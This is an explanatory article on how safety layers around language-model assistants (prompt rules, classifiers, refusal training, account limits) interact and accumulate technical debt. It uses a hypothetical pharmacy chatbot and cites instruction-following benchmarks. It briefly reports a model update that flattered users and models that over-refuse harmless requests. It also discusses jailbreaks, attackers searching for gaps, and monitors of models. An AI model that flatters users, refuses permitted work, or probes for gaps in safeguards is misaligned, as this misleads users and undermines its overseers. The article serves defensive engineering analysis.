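# When stacked safety patches make language models fragile

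## What a behavioural patch is and how safeguards are stacked

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece from the text so far. Companies train these models on very large collections of writing, then train them further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are assistants built on such models. Developers cannot foresee everything an assistant will do, so they find and correct some bad behaviour only during testing or after release.

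Many of these corrections add something to the system and leave the rest alone. A developer adds a rule to the assistant's standing instructions, trains the model further on refusals, puts a filter in front of it, or limits the length of conversations. These additions accumulate over months. Whether they make the system safer or more brittle is disputed and depends a good deal on how the parts connect.

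### The path of one request

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain runs a chat assistant on its website, using a model it rents from an AI company. A customer with a cold writes that the usual dose of a medicine did nothing and asks whether it is all right to take more than the packet allows.

The pharmacy supplies a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages. It might name the shop, set a polite tone and require the assistant to refer dosing questions to a pharmacist. The model reads the system prompt as text along with the conversation. The prompt works only as far as the model follows it, and it cannot inspect or block messages itself. Amanda Askell of Anthropic called it "a nudge" in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*).

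The customer's message often goes first to an input classifier. This is a type of safety classifier, a separate model that flags harmful inputs or outputs and is usually much smaller than the assistant's own. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one that sits between the user and the model and produces only a verdict and a set of scores. The application then uses these to let the message through, block it, send it to a larger model, ask the user to clarify, log it, or pass it to a human reviewer. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Fable 5 model and may hand a blocked request to its next most capable model. A flag can also change another layer. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes automatically adding instructions to the system prompt when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware.

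If the message passes, the model receives the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new question, and writes a reply. Refusal training shapes this reply. Developers train the model further on examples in which it declines harmful requests, which changes the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes. The resulting tendency to refuse is spread through the model, with no separate part that an engineer could easily inspect or switch off. The model might decline the customer's request, or it might repeat the limit on the packet and suggest a pharmacist.

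Some systems also check the reply while the model is writing it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each word. When the pattern suggests that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the reply and a separate check determines whether it resumes. OpenAI also scans conversations in two tiers. A fast classifier flags those that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model reviews only the flagged ones. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first tier because a flag leads to a closer look rather than a refusal.

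An output classifier checks what the model has written. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), it is the last check before the reply reaches the user, and it compares the reply with a list of what the assistant may do and a list of what it may not. The pharmacy's version would look for doses higher than the label allows. Some replies look harmless without the question, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced separate classifiers for prompts and replies with a single classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt.

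Account limits work over a longer period. OpenAI reviews accounts that cross set risk thresholds and may restrict, suspend or ban them. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes applying more sensitive filters to people who repeatedly break the company's policies, and removing the filters after a period of few or no violations. A session cap, which limits the turns or time a user may spend in one conversation, is cruder because it does not depend on content. With a cap of thirty turns, the pharmacy's assistant would end a conversation at the same point whether it was worrying or dull.

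### Who can change each layer, and how fast

A product team can write and publish a new prompt rule in minutes, though careful testing takes longer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline of one incident. On Friday 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing a GPT-4o update that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The problem was clear by Sunday. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

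Going back to an old model is fast because it already exists, but a corrected model needs new training and evaluation, which usually take weeks or more. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) reports that major model versions usually come out once or twice a year, with known safety gaps staying open in between.

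Classifiers fall between the prompt and the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a conventional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples without ever receiving the written policy behind the labels, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. At Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company that sells such a classifier, security staff find a new attack, analysts assess it, annotators label fresh data, and engineers retrain and redeploy the classifier. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts this cycle at a few days to a couple of weeks, or 16 to 24 hours once software agents do most of the work. A newer kind of classifier reads a written policy each time it runs, so its owner can change its behaviour by editing the policy.

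A session cap is a number in a product's settings, so a team can probably change it as quickly as it can change a prompt. Account thresholds are similar, although a person reviewing individual accounts will need longer.

Different people are responsible for these layers. At Anthropic, a Safeguards team writes the usage policy and runs detection and enforcement, while fine-tuning teams train the model. When the Safeguards team finds a problem, Anthropic says the teams can fix it by updating the reward models, which score the model's answers during training, or by adjusting the system prompt. The pharmacy rents the model and cannot retrain it, but it can write its own prompt, add filters, require customers to sign up, and warn, slow down or suspend those who misuse the service. Anthropic suggests all of these measures to companies that build on Claude.

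The first fix tends to go in the layer that is quickest to change, such as the system prompt. A prompt rule is also easy to try and to withdraw, and the team that hears the complaint often controls the prompt but has no authority over the weights. Askell described patching a trained model through its system prompt as "the less robust but faster way" of solving problems, but it is often the right choice while harm continues.

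The same preference appears in the next layer in, the classifier, which is quicker to change than the model. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that after a jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls, Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier aimed at the jailbreak technique. Anthropic had also launched Fable 5 with a deliberately broad biology classifier, reasoning that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release.

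A quick fix can be used until a slower one is ready. OpenAI used extra cautionary prompting to stop earlier models from overwriting users' data, then trained GPT-5.6 to avoid this without the extra prompting. But there is much less pressure to do the slower work once complaints stop. Software engineers use the term "technical debt" for the extra work that such a shortcut creates later.

### Failure modes, patches, deferral and removal

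Suppose that staff at the pharmacy read through old conversations and find that the assistant often approves a larger dose when a customer reports that the usual one failed. This is a failure mode, a recurring way in which the system does what its developer meant to prevent. Suppose also that, unknown to the staff, the cause lies in training, where human raters gave higher marks to answers that agreed with the user.

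The team adds a rule to the system prompt that the assistant must never approve more than the labelled dose. This rule is a behavioural patch, a change made to stop a specific unwanted behaviour without finding or removing its cause. The assistant stops approving larger doses, but some weeks later a customer asks how soon they can take the next dose, and it agrees to an interval so short that the day's total would exceed the daily limit.

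The team deferred the failure. It was hidden or rarer for a time, then came back when a customer worded the question differently. It would also be deferral if the failure returned after a colleague shortened the prompt and dropped the rule, or after the AI company trained the model further for an unrelated purpose.

To remove the fault instead, the AI company would trace the approvals to the raters' marks, correct the marks and retrain the model. The pharmacy would then delete its rule, and the assistant would no longer approve too much when testers asked about doses in many different ways.

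The layer where someone makes a change does not determine whether the result is deferral or removal. If the AI company had trained the model on a few hundred refusals of one kind of dosing question, the question about intervals might still have got through, which would be deferral even though the change was in the weights. If the cause was instead an old instruction in the prompt to go along with customers' preferences, deleting it could achieve removal in a minute.

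The term "patch" is borrowed loosely from software, where it normally means an edit to the faulty code. Arif and colleagues instead attach a short learned prefix to a model's input, which steers its answers toward those of a safer model without changing any of the original weights. Whatever produced the unsafe answers is still in the weights, so a customer who leaves off the prefix gets the original model.

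### Jailbreaks and the two error rates

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Usually someone has designed it for that purpose, whereas the pharmacy's customer was not attacking anything. Developers differ on which safeguards the term covers. In its GPT-5.6 tests, OpenAI uses it for prompts meant to get round refusal training and tries them on the model alone, so a jailbreak that succeeds there may still fail against the full stack of safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues count attempts to get round any safeguard. They reserve "universal jailbreak" for a strategy that works consistently on most of the harmful questions tested in a given field.

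Two rates describe how well a layer separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The miss rate is the share of harmful requests it lets through. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests it blocks or declines. The counts below are invented.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Blocked or declined | 90 | 20 |
| Let through | 10 | 980 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 |

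The miss rate is 10 out of 100, or 10 percent, and the false refusal rate is 20 out of 1,000, or 2 percent. Many researchers instead report recall, the share of harmful requests that a layer catches, which is 90 percent here.

Even a 2 percent rate of false refusals can mean that most refused requests are harmless, because harmful requests are rare in most ordinary traffic. Suppose that one request in a thousand is harmful. Out of a million requests, this layer would stop 900 harmful ones and 19,980 harmless ones, so about 96 percent of the requests it stopped would be harmless. Developers therefore watch false refusals closely. Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which a request is flagged. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also stops more harmless ones. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*,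 sets each classifier's threshold so that it flags 1 percent of 10,000 harmless prompts, then compares how much harm each one catches. Without a common setting like this, a classifier could look better simply by flagging more of everything.

### Two expectations about a growing stack

One expectation is that layers back each other up. Under what OpenAI calls "defense in depth", an attacker has to get past every layer, and because serious harm usually takes many steps, each layer gets repeated chances to stop it. Ming and colleagues point out that refusals trained into a model offer no second line of defence once someone gets round them. Extra layers can also provide protection while developers do the slower work of retraining the model. All of this depends on the layers making different mistakes, and OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers in order "to decorrelate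 our safeguards".

The other expectation is that layers hide causes and come to depend on each other. A patch that stops the complaints also removes the evidence that would have led someone to the cause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company's monitors for unauthorised behaviour "cannot replace good alignment" as models grow more capable. Sensible engineering can make layers depend on each other. If the pharmacy tunes its output classifier on replies written under the current system prompt, a new prompt will produce kinds of replies that the classifier was not tuned on. *Persona Guardrail* uses the same classifier model on inputs and outputs, which simplifies maintenance and keeps classifications consistent, but if the model misclassifies a topic in the input, it may well do the same in the output.

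The two expectations lead to different predictions about the joint miss rate, which is the share of harmful requests that every layer lets through. Suppose the pharmacy adds a second layer that also misses 10 harmful requests in 100. If the two layers' mistakes are unrelated, about one harmful request in 100 gets past both. If both layers miss the same ten, the joint miss rate stays at 10 percent, and the second layer adds only expense and false refusals. The expectations also differ on what happens when someone changes or removes a layer. If the other layers provide real backup, failures should rise only a little. If the layer was hiding the cause of an earlier failure, that failure should return, possibly in a part of the system that nobody had changed.

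## What technical-debt research predicts about stacked corrections

Technical debt is a concept from ordinary software that a group of Google engineers applied in 2015 to systems that learn from data. Both versions describe what tends to happen when people keep correcting a system by adding to it. Neither was about chat assistants, but the descriptions are detailed enough to give testable predictions about safety layers.

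### Where the debt comes from

Around 1990, Ward Cunningham was working on WyCash, a program for managing financial portfolios. He had to explain to his boss why the team kept reorganising code that already worked, and he chose a financial comparison because the software was financial. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," Cunningham (1992) wrote in *Technical Debt*. A little debt speeds up the work if the team soon repays it with a rewrite, but it becomes dangerous if nobody repays it.

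In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, the transcript of a later video, Cunningham explains that debt builds up when programmers learn something about a problem after release and never put that knowledge back into the program. The interest is the time they lose whenever the program's structure doesn't match what they now know. If a team only adds features and never reorganises the program, all work on it takes longer and longer. Cunningham rejects the common reading that the metaphor is about careless code.

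The pharmacy's dosing rule can become debt of this kind. The staff wrote it without knowing that raters had rewarded agreement, and if they later learned the cause and changed nothing, the debt would accrue interest. Ward Cunningham thought it a good idea to release software early and learn from it, so publishing the rule quickly was not the mistake. But he added the condition that the code should reflect what the programmers understood at the time, so that whoever reorganises it later can tell what they were thinking. A prompt rule that gives no reason does not meet this condition.

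### Corrections built on corrections

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) argued that machine learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code plus others of their own. In an ordinary program, a programmer can rewrite one well-separated part, and the rest will work as before if that part still meets its specification. Learned models lack such boundaries because engineers use learning when they cannot specify the desired behaviour.

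The engineers summarize the result as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a model weighs a hundred inputs to predict whether someone will click on an advertisement. If the values of one input shift, retraining may change the weights on the other 99. Adding or removing an input can do the same, as can changing the training settings, the choice of data or a threshold.

A correction cascade is a chain of models or rules, each built to correct the output of the one before. It usually starts when a team has a model for one problem and needs to solve a slightly different one. The quick solution is to train a small second model that adjusts the first model's output. Then someone builds a third on the second. Sculley and colleagues warn that such a chain can end in an "improvement deadlock", where making any single component more accurate makes the whole system worse.

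Suppose the pharmacy has a model that reads a chat and estimates how many milligrams of a medicine the customer has taken that day, and its estimates are 500 mg too low. One team adds a 400 mg correction. A second team finds that the corrected estimates are still 100 mg too low and adds its own correction.

| | First model's error | First correction | Second correction | Final error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
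| As built | −500 | +400 | +100 | 0 |
| Better first model | −100 | +400 | +100 | +400 |
| Better first correction | −500 | +500 | +100 | +100 |

The improved first model has a fifth of its old error, but the final estimate is now 400 mg too high, so the assistant would turn away customers who could safely take another dose. Making the first correction exact also makes the final estimate worse. A team that judges changes by the final estimate would reject both improvements. Retraining every later correction whenever an earlier part changes would solve this, but while that is manageable in one office, it is hard when several companies own the parts. Sculley and colleagues prefer to teach the first model the corrections directly, adding inputs that distinguish the cases, or to accept the extra work of a separate model.

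The 2015 paper contains no experiments. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 60 studies, classes it as a conceptual essay drawn from experience at Google. Experiments on other systems show the effect, though it is mostly small.

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studied an image-captioning system with three learned parts. One part lists words for what is in a picture, another writes candidate captions from those words without access to the picture, and the last picks the best caption. The researchers paid people online to correct the output of one part at a time on 1,000 images, then ran the rest of the system on the corrected output. With no corrections, 57.8 percent of the captions were satisfactory. Correcting the objects in the word list raised this to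 69.1 percent, but correcting the activities lowered it to 57.1 percent, partly because the caption writer could not always make a sensible sentence from the accurate words. That 0.7-point fall is only seven images and could be chance. Correcting all three parts together raised the share to 86.9 percent, so this system was not in a deadlock.

Nushi and colleagues left the later parts unchanged after each correction, which might explain the fall. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) retrained the later parts of their system, which detects cars and pedestrians with a pair of cameras, using a model that compares the two images to work out distances. A replacement model cut the error from 1.28 to 1.21, but one car detector's average precision, a score out of 100 for finding cars without false alarms, still fell from 39.91 to 38.75 after retraining. The replacement was better on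 nearby objects but worse on distant ones, and most of the cars were fairly far away.

The same type of detector lost more on pedestrians, where its score fell from 34.42 to 27.64, and retraining alone did not fix the problem. Wu and colleagues suspected that noisy data about distant pedestrians was interfering with training, so they trained the detector only on people within 20 metres. With this change, the better distance model raised the score from 30.53 to 34.20.

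An obvious defence is to run several models and combine their verdicts, which engineers call an ensemble. Sculley and colleagues point out that many ensembles work well because the models' errors are unrelated, so the system depends on the errors staying unrelated. Suppose that, out of 100 numbered harmful requests, classifier A misses 1 to 20 and classifier B misses 21 to 30, so no request gets past both. Engineers then retrain A, and it now misses only requests 21 to 30. A's miss rate has halved, but the joint miss rate has risen from zero to 10 percent, which a test of A alone would not show.

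### Parts that outlast their use

Some parts of a system contribute almost nothing but stay anyway. An input may have helped an early version of a model and become redundant as engineers added better ones. A team in a hurry may also test a bundle of inputs, find that it helps, and keep all of them.

Sculley and colleagues give the example of a company that changes its product numbers and, to ease the transition, feeds both the old and the new numbers to a model. The model keeps relying on the old numbers for some products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model's predictions for those products get worse. They recommend regular tests that leave out each input in turn, so that engineers find unnecessary inputs before they cause trouble.

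Settings build up in a similar way. In a mature system, lines of configuration can far outnumber lines of conventional code, and Sculley and colleagues saw researchers and engineers treat configuration as an afterthought, sometimes without testing it. Often, someone sets a filter's threshold by hand, a colleague later retrains the filter, and the old threshold no longer gives the same balance of errors. A safety stack has many such settings, including a threshold for each classifier, the session length cap and the account limits.

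Abandoned code paths are another hazard. Programmers often try an idea as an optional branch inside the live program, because this takes little work, and leave it there when they move on. Each branch that can be on or off doubles the number of possible combinations, so ten branches give 1,024, and nobody tests them all. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

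### Fixes in ordinary software that missed the cause

Researchers have much more evidence on ordinary software, where they can read each fix and check whether it worked. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled post-release fixes in Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. At least 14.8 to 24.4 percent of the fixes were incorrect and affected users. For concurrency bugs, which involve the timing of simultaneous operations, the figure was 39 percent. Many of the people who wrote or reviewed these fixes did not know the code well, and 27 percent of the incorrect fixes came from developers who had never edited the file.

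Security records give a much lower figure. Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, collected 25,113 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in open-source software and found 1,646 with more than one patch. In about half of those, developers were repeating a fix in other versions or projects. In 641, or about 2.6 percent of all the vulnerabilities, the first patch was incomplete, and in 119 a patch introduced a new bug. Some records are in both groups. The 2.6 percent is probably an underestimate because, as *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) points out, public records tend to list the patch that claims to fix a flaw and leave out later corrections.

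One of the incomplete fixes was in the Linux file system. A programmer added a check that rejected numbers above a maximum, but the program could misread a very large number as negative and let it through. A second patch fixed this 18 days later. In 16 other records, developers knowingly released a workaround first and a full fix later, much as a company might add a prompt rule while it retrains a model. Qi and colleagues advise users to remove a workaround once the full fix is out, because the workaround can keep blocking legitimate functions.

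Fixes that cause new bugs can form chains. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,579 regression bugs, which are failures of something that used to work. It found 133 of them, or 8.4 percent, on chains where the fix for one bug introduced the next. In the kernel version where the study compared chained and isolated bugs, the chained ones took 2.4 times as long to fix. One chain in the graphics code lasted 290 days, and its main developer wrote of wanting to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix". But most chains ended quickly, and the longest had six steps, counting each new bug and each fix as one.

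The problem is worse where attackers are involved. Maddie Stone of Project Zero, a Google security team, reviewed the zero-days that researchers caught attackers using each year. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch is publicly available. Many of them were close variants of flaws that were already known.

| Period | Zero-days detected | Variants of known flaws |
|---|---:|---:|
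| 2020 | 24 | 6 |
| First half of 2022 | 18 | at least 9 |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 |

The 2020 figures are from *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021). The half-year count is from Stone (2022), and the full-year count, which includes that half, is from *The ups and downs of 0-days* (Stone, 2023).

Stone found that vendors often blocked only the path that a particular exploit had taken and left the underlying flaw in place. In Internet Explorer, one attacker exploited four similar flaws within about two years, using the same method each time. After one of Microsoft's patches, the original demonstration of the flaw still worked. Stone also describes a flaw in WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, that developers fixed in 2013 and accidentally reintroduced in 2016. Attackers were using it in 2022.

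These figures are shares of the attacks that researchers detected, so they don't measure the share of patches that fail. A vendor could properly fix 99 of every 100 flaws and still see half of the attacks come through the remaining one, because attackers have good reason to return to a flaw they already understand. Hurried patches can therefore do disproportionate harm even if they are rare.

### Four predictions about safety layers

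Together, the debt literature and the record of software fixes suggest four things about a stack of safeguards around a language model.

1. Changing one layer alters what the others do. A test would change a single layer, leave the rest alone, and compare the other layers' miss rates and false refusal rates before and after. The effect should be greatest in layers that work on the changed layer's output. A new system prompt should therefore affect an output classifier, whereas an input classifier that reads only the customer's first message would perform exactly as before. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that prompts, filters and further training can reinforce, conflict with or alter each other, and that their combined effects become hard to trace. Their argument is conceptual and comes without measurements.

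2. Layers become hard to remove. Developers should be keeping layers whose purpose nobody remembers, and taking one out should sometimes cause failures that seem to have nothing to do with it. A long-lived layer is weak evidence, because it may have lasted simply by being useful. The prediction would be wrong if developers could routinely delete old layers and failures rose only where they expected.

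3. Some layers add cost but no coverage. Developers can test this by leaving out each layer in turn and counting the harmful requests that only this layer stopped, along with the harmless ones that only it blocked. If it stopped no harmful requests of its own, it adds expense and perhaps false refusals. But two layers that catch exactly the same requests will both look useless in this test, and a developer who then removes both will lose the coverage. It is safer to remove one and run the test again.

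4. A stack is worth less than its parts suggest when errors coincide. The test is to multiply the layers' separate miss rates and compare the result with the joint miss rate. For the pharmacy's two layers, which each miss 10 percent, the product is 1 percent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the joint miss rate would be 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 3.7 percent. How strongly the errors of real safeguards correlate is something only measurement can settle.

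The fourth prediction is the least controversial, because people who favour layering already accept it. The first two come more directly from the idea of debt and would support it more strongly if they held.

### How far the analogy holds

In the milligram example, each correction changes the number it passes on, whereas many safety layers only block requests. If any layer can stop a request and nothing else changes, adding another cannot let more harmful requests through, however poor the new layer is. Coverage falls only if someone also changes another layer, perhaps relaxing it because the new one seems to make it redundant. This advantage over correction cascades does not extend to safety layers that change the model's behaviour, such as prompt rules and refusal training, where a new addition can disturb an old one.

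Attackers make the comparison less favourable. An ordinary bug does harm roughly in proportion to how often people encounter it, but attackers search for gaps. If 1 percent of the wordings of a harmful request get past every layer, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts with random wordings has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, chance of succeeding at least once. A low joint miss rate on a fixed set of test requests can therefore overstate the protection, and Stone's counts are probably a better guide to safety layers than studies of accidental bugs.

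Even so, defences against attackers can work. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-days in 2025, within the previous four years' range of 60 to 100 a year. Browsers accounted for less than 10 percent of them, a historical low, which suggests that years of hardening have worked, although attackers have also become better at hiding. The share aimed at business software and equipment reached a record 48 percent. Strengthening one target seems to have pushed attackers towards others. A similar shift would be a gain for a safety stack if the remaining routes took more effort or led to less serious harm.

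The analogy is weaker for repayment. Ward Cunningham's programmers could rewrite their code to express what they had learned. An engineer who learns that raters rewarded agreement has no such lines to rewrite and must retrain the model, which may change its behaviour in many other places, consistent with the principle that "changing anything changes everything". Prompts, written policies, thresholds and session caps are ordinary text and numbers that a team can tidy up like any other code, so repaying debt bit by bit suits them better than it suits trained refusals.

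New models can also cancel debt in a way that has no counterpart in Ward Cunningham's account. If the next model no longer has a fault, developers can immediately remove every rule written to contain it. For example, GPT-5.6 no longer needed OpenAI's extra prompting against overwriting users' data. The pharmacy could get the same benefit by renting the newer model, without doing any training. This counts against the second prediction, at least for patches that a developer can easily switch off.

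But replacing the model is about the largest change a team can make to a stack, so the first prediction applies fully. The thresholds and classifiers were tuned to the old model's replies, and *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) counts hidden ties between prompts and particular model versions as "prompt debt". A team worried about breaking something may copy all its old rules across and never learn which ones the new model needs. It could instead test the new model without the old patches before release, check for each failure they were meant to stop, and restore only the patches whose failures return.

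## How system prompt rules pile up, conflict and are removed

Developers can delete a system prompt rule as quickly as they can add one, but they do not always do so. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, and those of several coding tools are also public, so outsiders can track individual rules from one version to the next.

### How a rule acts on the reply

The model receives the pharmacy's dosing rule as part of one long sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. It predicts each new token from all the earlier ones, some of which affect the prediction much more than others. The rule's tokens make the model more likely to send the customer to a pharmacist and less likely to approve another tablet. The rule doesn't change the model's weights, so its effect ends when someone deletes the rule.

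The model processes the rules on tone, length and the shop's name in the same calculation, with no separate step to check each one. One early choice can therefore determine whether it follows several rules. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave GPT-5-mini eight instructions, one of which was to reply in JSON, a rigid data format. Following that instruction made the model break four others, which asked for a short title, a section on assumptions, a closing summary line and all-lowercase text, without any sign of an error.

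A model's activations can show which of two conflicting instructions it will follow. Llama-3.1-8B mostly follows the user when the user contradicts the system prompt, but *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that a simple readout of the activations still distinguishes the conflicts in which it follows the system prompt. Shifting the activations in a suitable direction raised compliance with the system prompt from 13 to 53 percent. The experiment covered one model and four conflicts, all about matters such as formatting and style.

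### How many instructions a model can follow

IFScale is the best-known test of how many instructions a model can follow at once. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list of up to 500. When the list had 500 words, the best model included 68 percent of them.

That limit has since risen. In *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI systems, describes rerunning the test in May 2026. The newer models did so well at 500 words that Arize had to lengthen the list. GPT-5.5 included 99 percent of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip, while Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at that length. DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words at around 750. Arize puts the usual ceiling near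 2,000 instructions, up from 200 or 300 a year earlier.

Required words are an undemanding kind of rule, since they rarely get in each other's way. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, used a more varied set, including word counts, forbidden words, an exact closing sentence and a fixed number of paragraphs. Five models each wrote 960 short essays under 10 to 160 rules, and a program checked every rule. These are the percentages of essays that broke none of them:

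| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

The last column makes the problem look worse than it is. If a model follows each of 80 rules 95 percent of the time, and its lapses are unrelated, only about 1.7 percent (0.95⁸⁰) of its replies will follow all 80. But a reply that breaks only a rule about paragraph counts does little harm. The pharmacy would care whether the broken rule was the one about doses, and none of these tests includes such a rule.

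Having more rules to follow makes models somewhat less reliable, even when the rules cannot conflict. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, had GPT-4o mini, an old, small model, swap words in meaningless text, with one independent rule for each word. The model could handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95 percent of the swaps correctly, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. *LIFT* (2026) tested how well models meet the constraints on one section of a document as constraints on the other sections increase. Each increase lowered GPT-5 nano's score by 5.5 percent, GPT-5.5's by only 1.5 percent, and Kimi K3's by almost nothing.

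Conflict between instructions does far more damage. Anand and Chattaraj drew random sets from a pool of 22 instructions and gave them to three models. With one instruction, the models followed it about 96 percent of the time. With twenty, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60 percent of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43 percent and GPT-5-mini 20 percent. The pool's JSON instruction rules out nine others, and a random set of twenty nearly always contains it and most of those nine, so no model could have scored close to 100 percent. In perhaps 5 to 12 percent of the possible pairs, a model could have followed both instructions but usually didn't. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) likewise found that growing conflict was an important reason compliance fell as the number of instructions rose from two to ten.

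The comparison is rough because the tests used different models, but twenty conflicting rules seem to do more harm than several hundred compatible ones. Checking a new rule against the old ones therefore probably matters more than keeping the prompt short. Reorganizing the rules can also help. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each set once, grouping related instructions, merging duplicates and noting which of two conflicting rules takes precedence. For sets of eight or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's score by 11 percentage points and Gemini's by about 3, but made no reliable difference to Sonnet's.

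### Which rule wins

A team in a hurry may well add its new rule at the end of the prompt, which could be the worst place for it. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models pairs of instructions that no single reply could satisfy. When both instructions were in the system message, models followed the second only 11 to 36 percent of the time, depending on the model. If a patch contradicts an older line above it, a model would therefore usually follow the older line. The user would seldom find out, because at most 3 percent of the replies flagged or hedged a conflict. The study did not include commercial frontier models, which may behave differently.

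Checking rules for conflicts in advance is hard. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026), researchers gave two models a list of coding rules and asked which ones a new rule would conflict with. Running the code exposed one conflict that neither model found in five attempts. The researchers then wrote new rules that deliberately opposed existing ones. One model identified nine of the eleven opposing pairs, and the other identified five.

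Conflicts with the user matter more for safety. Developers want models to put the system prompt ahead of the user's message. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models and found that they did not reliably do this, even for simple formatting. Results from 2026 are better but vary by model. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) used 499 scenarios in which the user challenged a system rule, and ran each one five times on 32 model configurations. The models kept to the system rule 84.6 percent of the time on average, with GPT-5.4 at 98.3 percent and Qwen 3 235B at 60.4 percent.

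The wording of the rule made a large difference. Average compliance was 78.3 percent with a plainly stated rule and 93.2 percent when the rule included an instruction to ignore attempts to override it. Compliance fell to 85.0 percent with a still stricter version that prescribed the exact refusal, but replies that kept the rule without using that refusal were counted as failures, so models may have followed the rule itself just as often.

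The models obeyed narrow prohibitions more often than broad ones. They respected a ban on one tool 89.5 percent of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2 percent of the time. The pharmacy's rule "Never approve more than the labelled dose" is narrow enough that the model will probably follow it, but too narrow to cover the question about intervals. A broader rule could cover that question, but the model would probably follow it less often. The models also did slightly worse on indirect requests, where an ordinary-looking task would break a rule the user never mentions, than on requests that openly challenged a rule.

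A prompt can also clash with another layer. During Arize's rerun, Claude Opus 4.7 often refused to write the report, and Arize had to filter the list of required words before most of the runs worked. Arize believes a safety classifier was reacting to combinations of words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". If that is right, a system prompt that lists dangerous substances to forbid them could cause the same problem. This would be a small example of the first prediction from technical debt, that changing one layer alters what the others do.

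### What a safety rule changes

A safety rule in the prompt might help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might just make the model refuse more of both. A count of refused harmful requests cannot separate the two effects. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used a method from psychology that can. If H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F is its false refusal rate, then

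- discriminability is d′ = z(H) − z(F), and
- the criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model separates the two kinds of request better. A lower c means that it refuses more readily.

One study tested 13 models with eight types of system prompt, each in a vague, an explicit and a very explicit form. The average criterion, which is lower when a model refuses more readily, was 0.553 under prompts that encouraged direct answers and 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusal. It fell in every model. Discriminability, which measures how well a model separates requests it should refuse from those it should answer, changed much less. Even the significant differences were between averages as close as 2.25 and 2.46, and the direction of change varied from model to model. More explicit prompts also produced more refusals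 without reliably improving discriminability.

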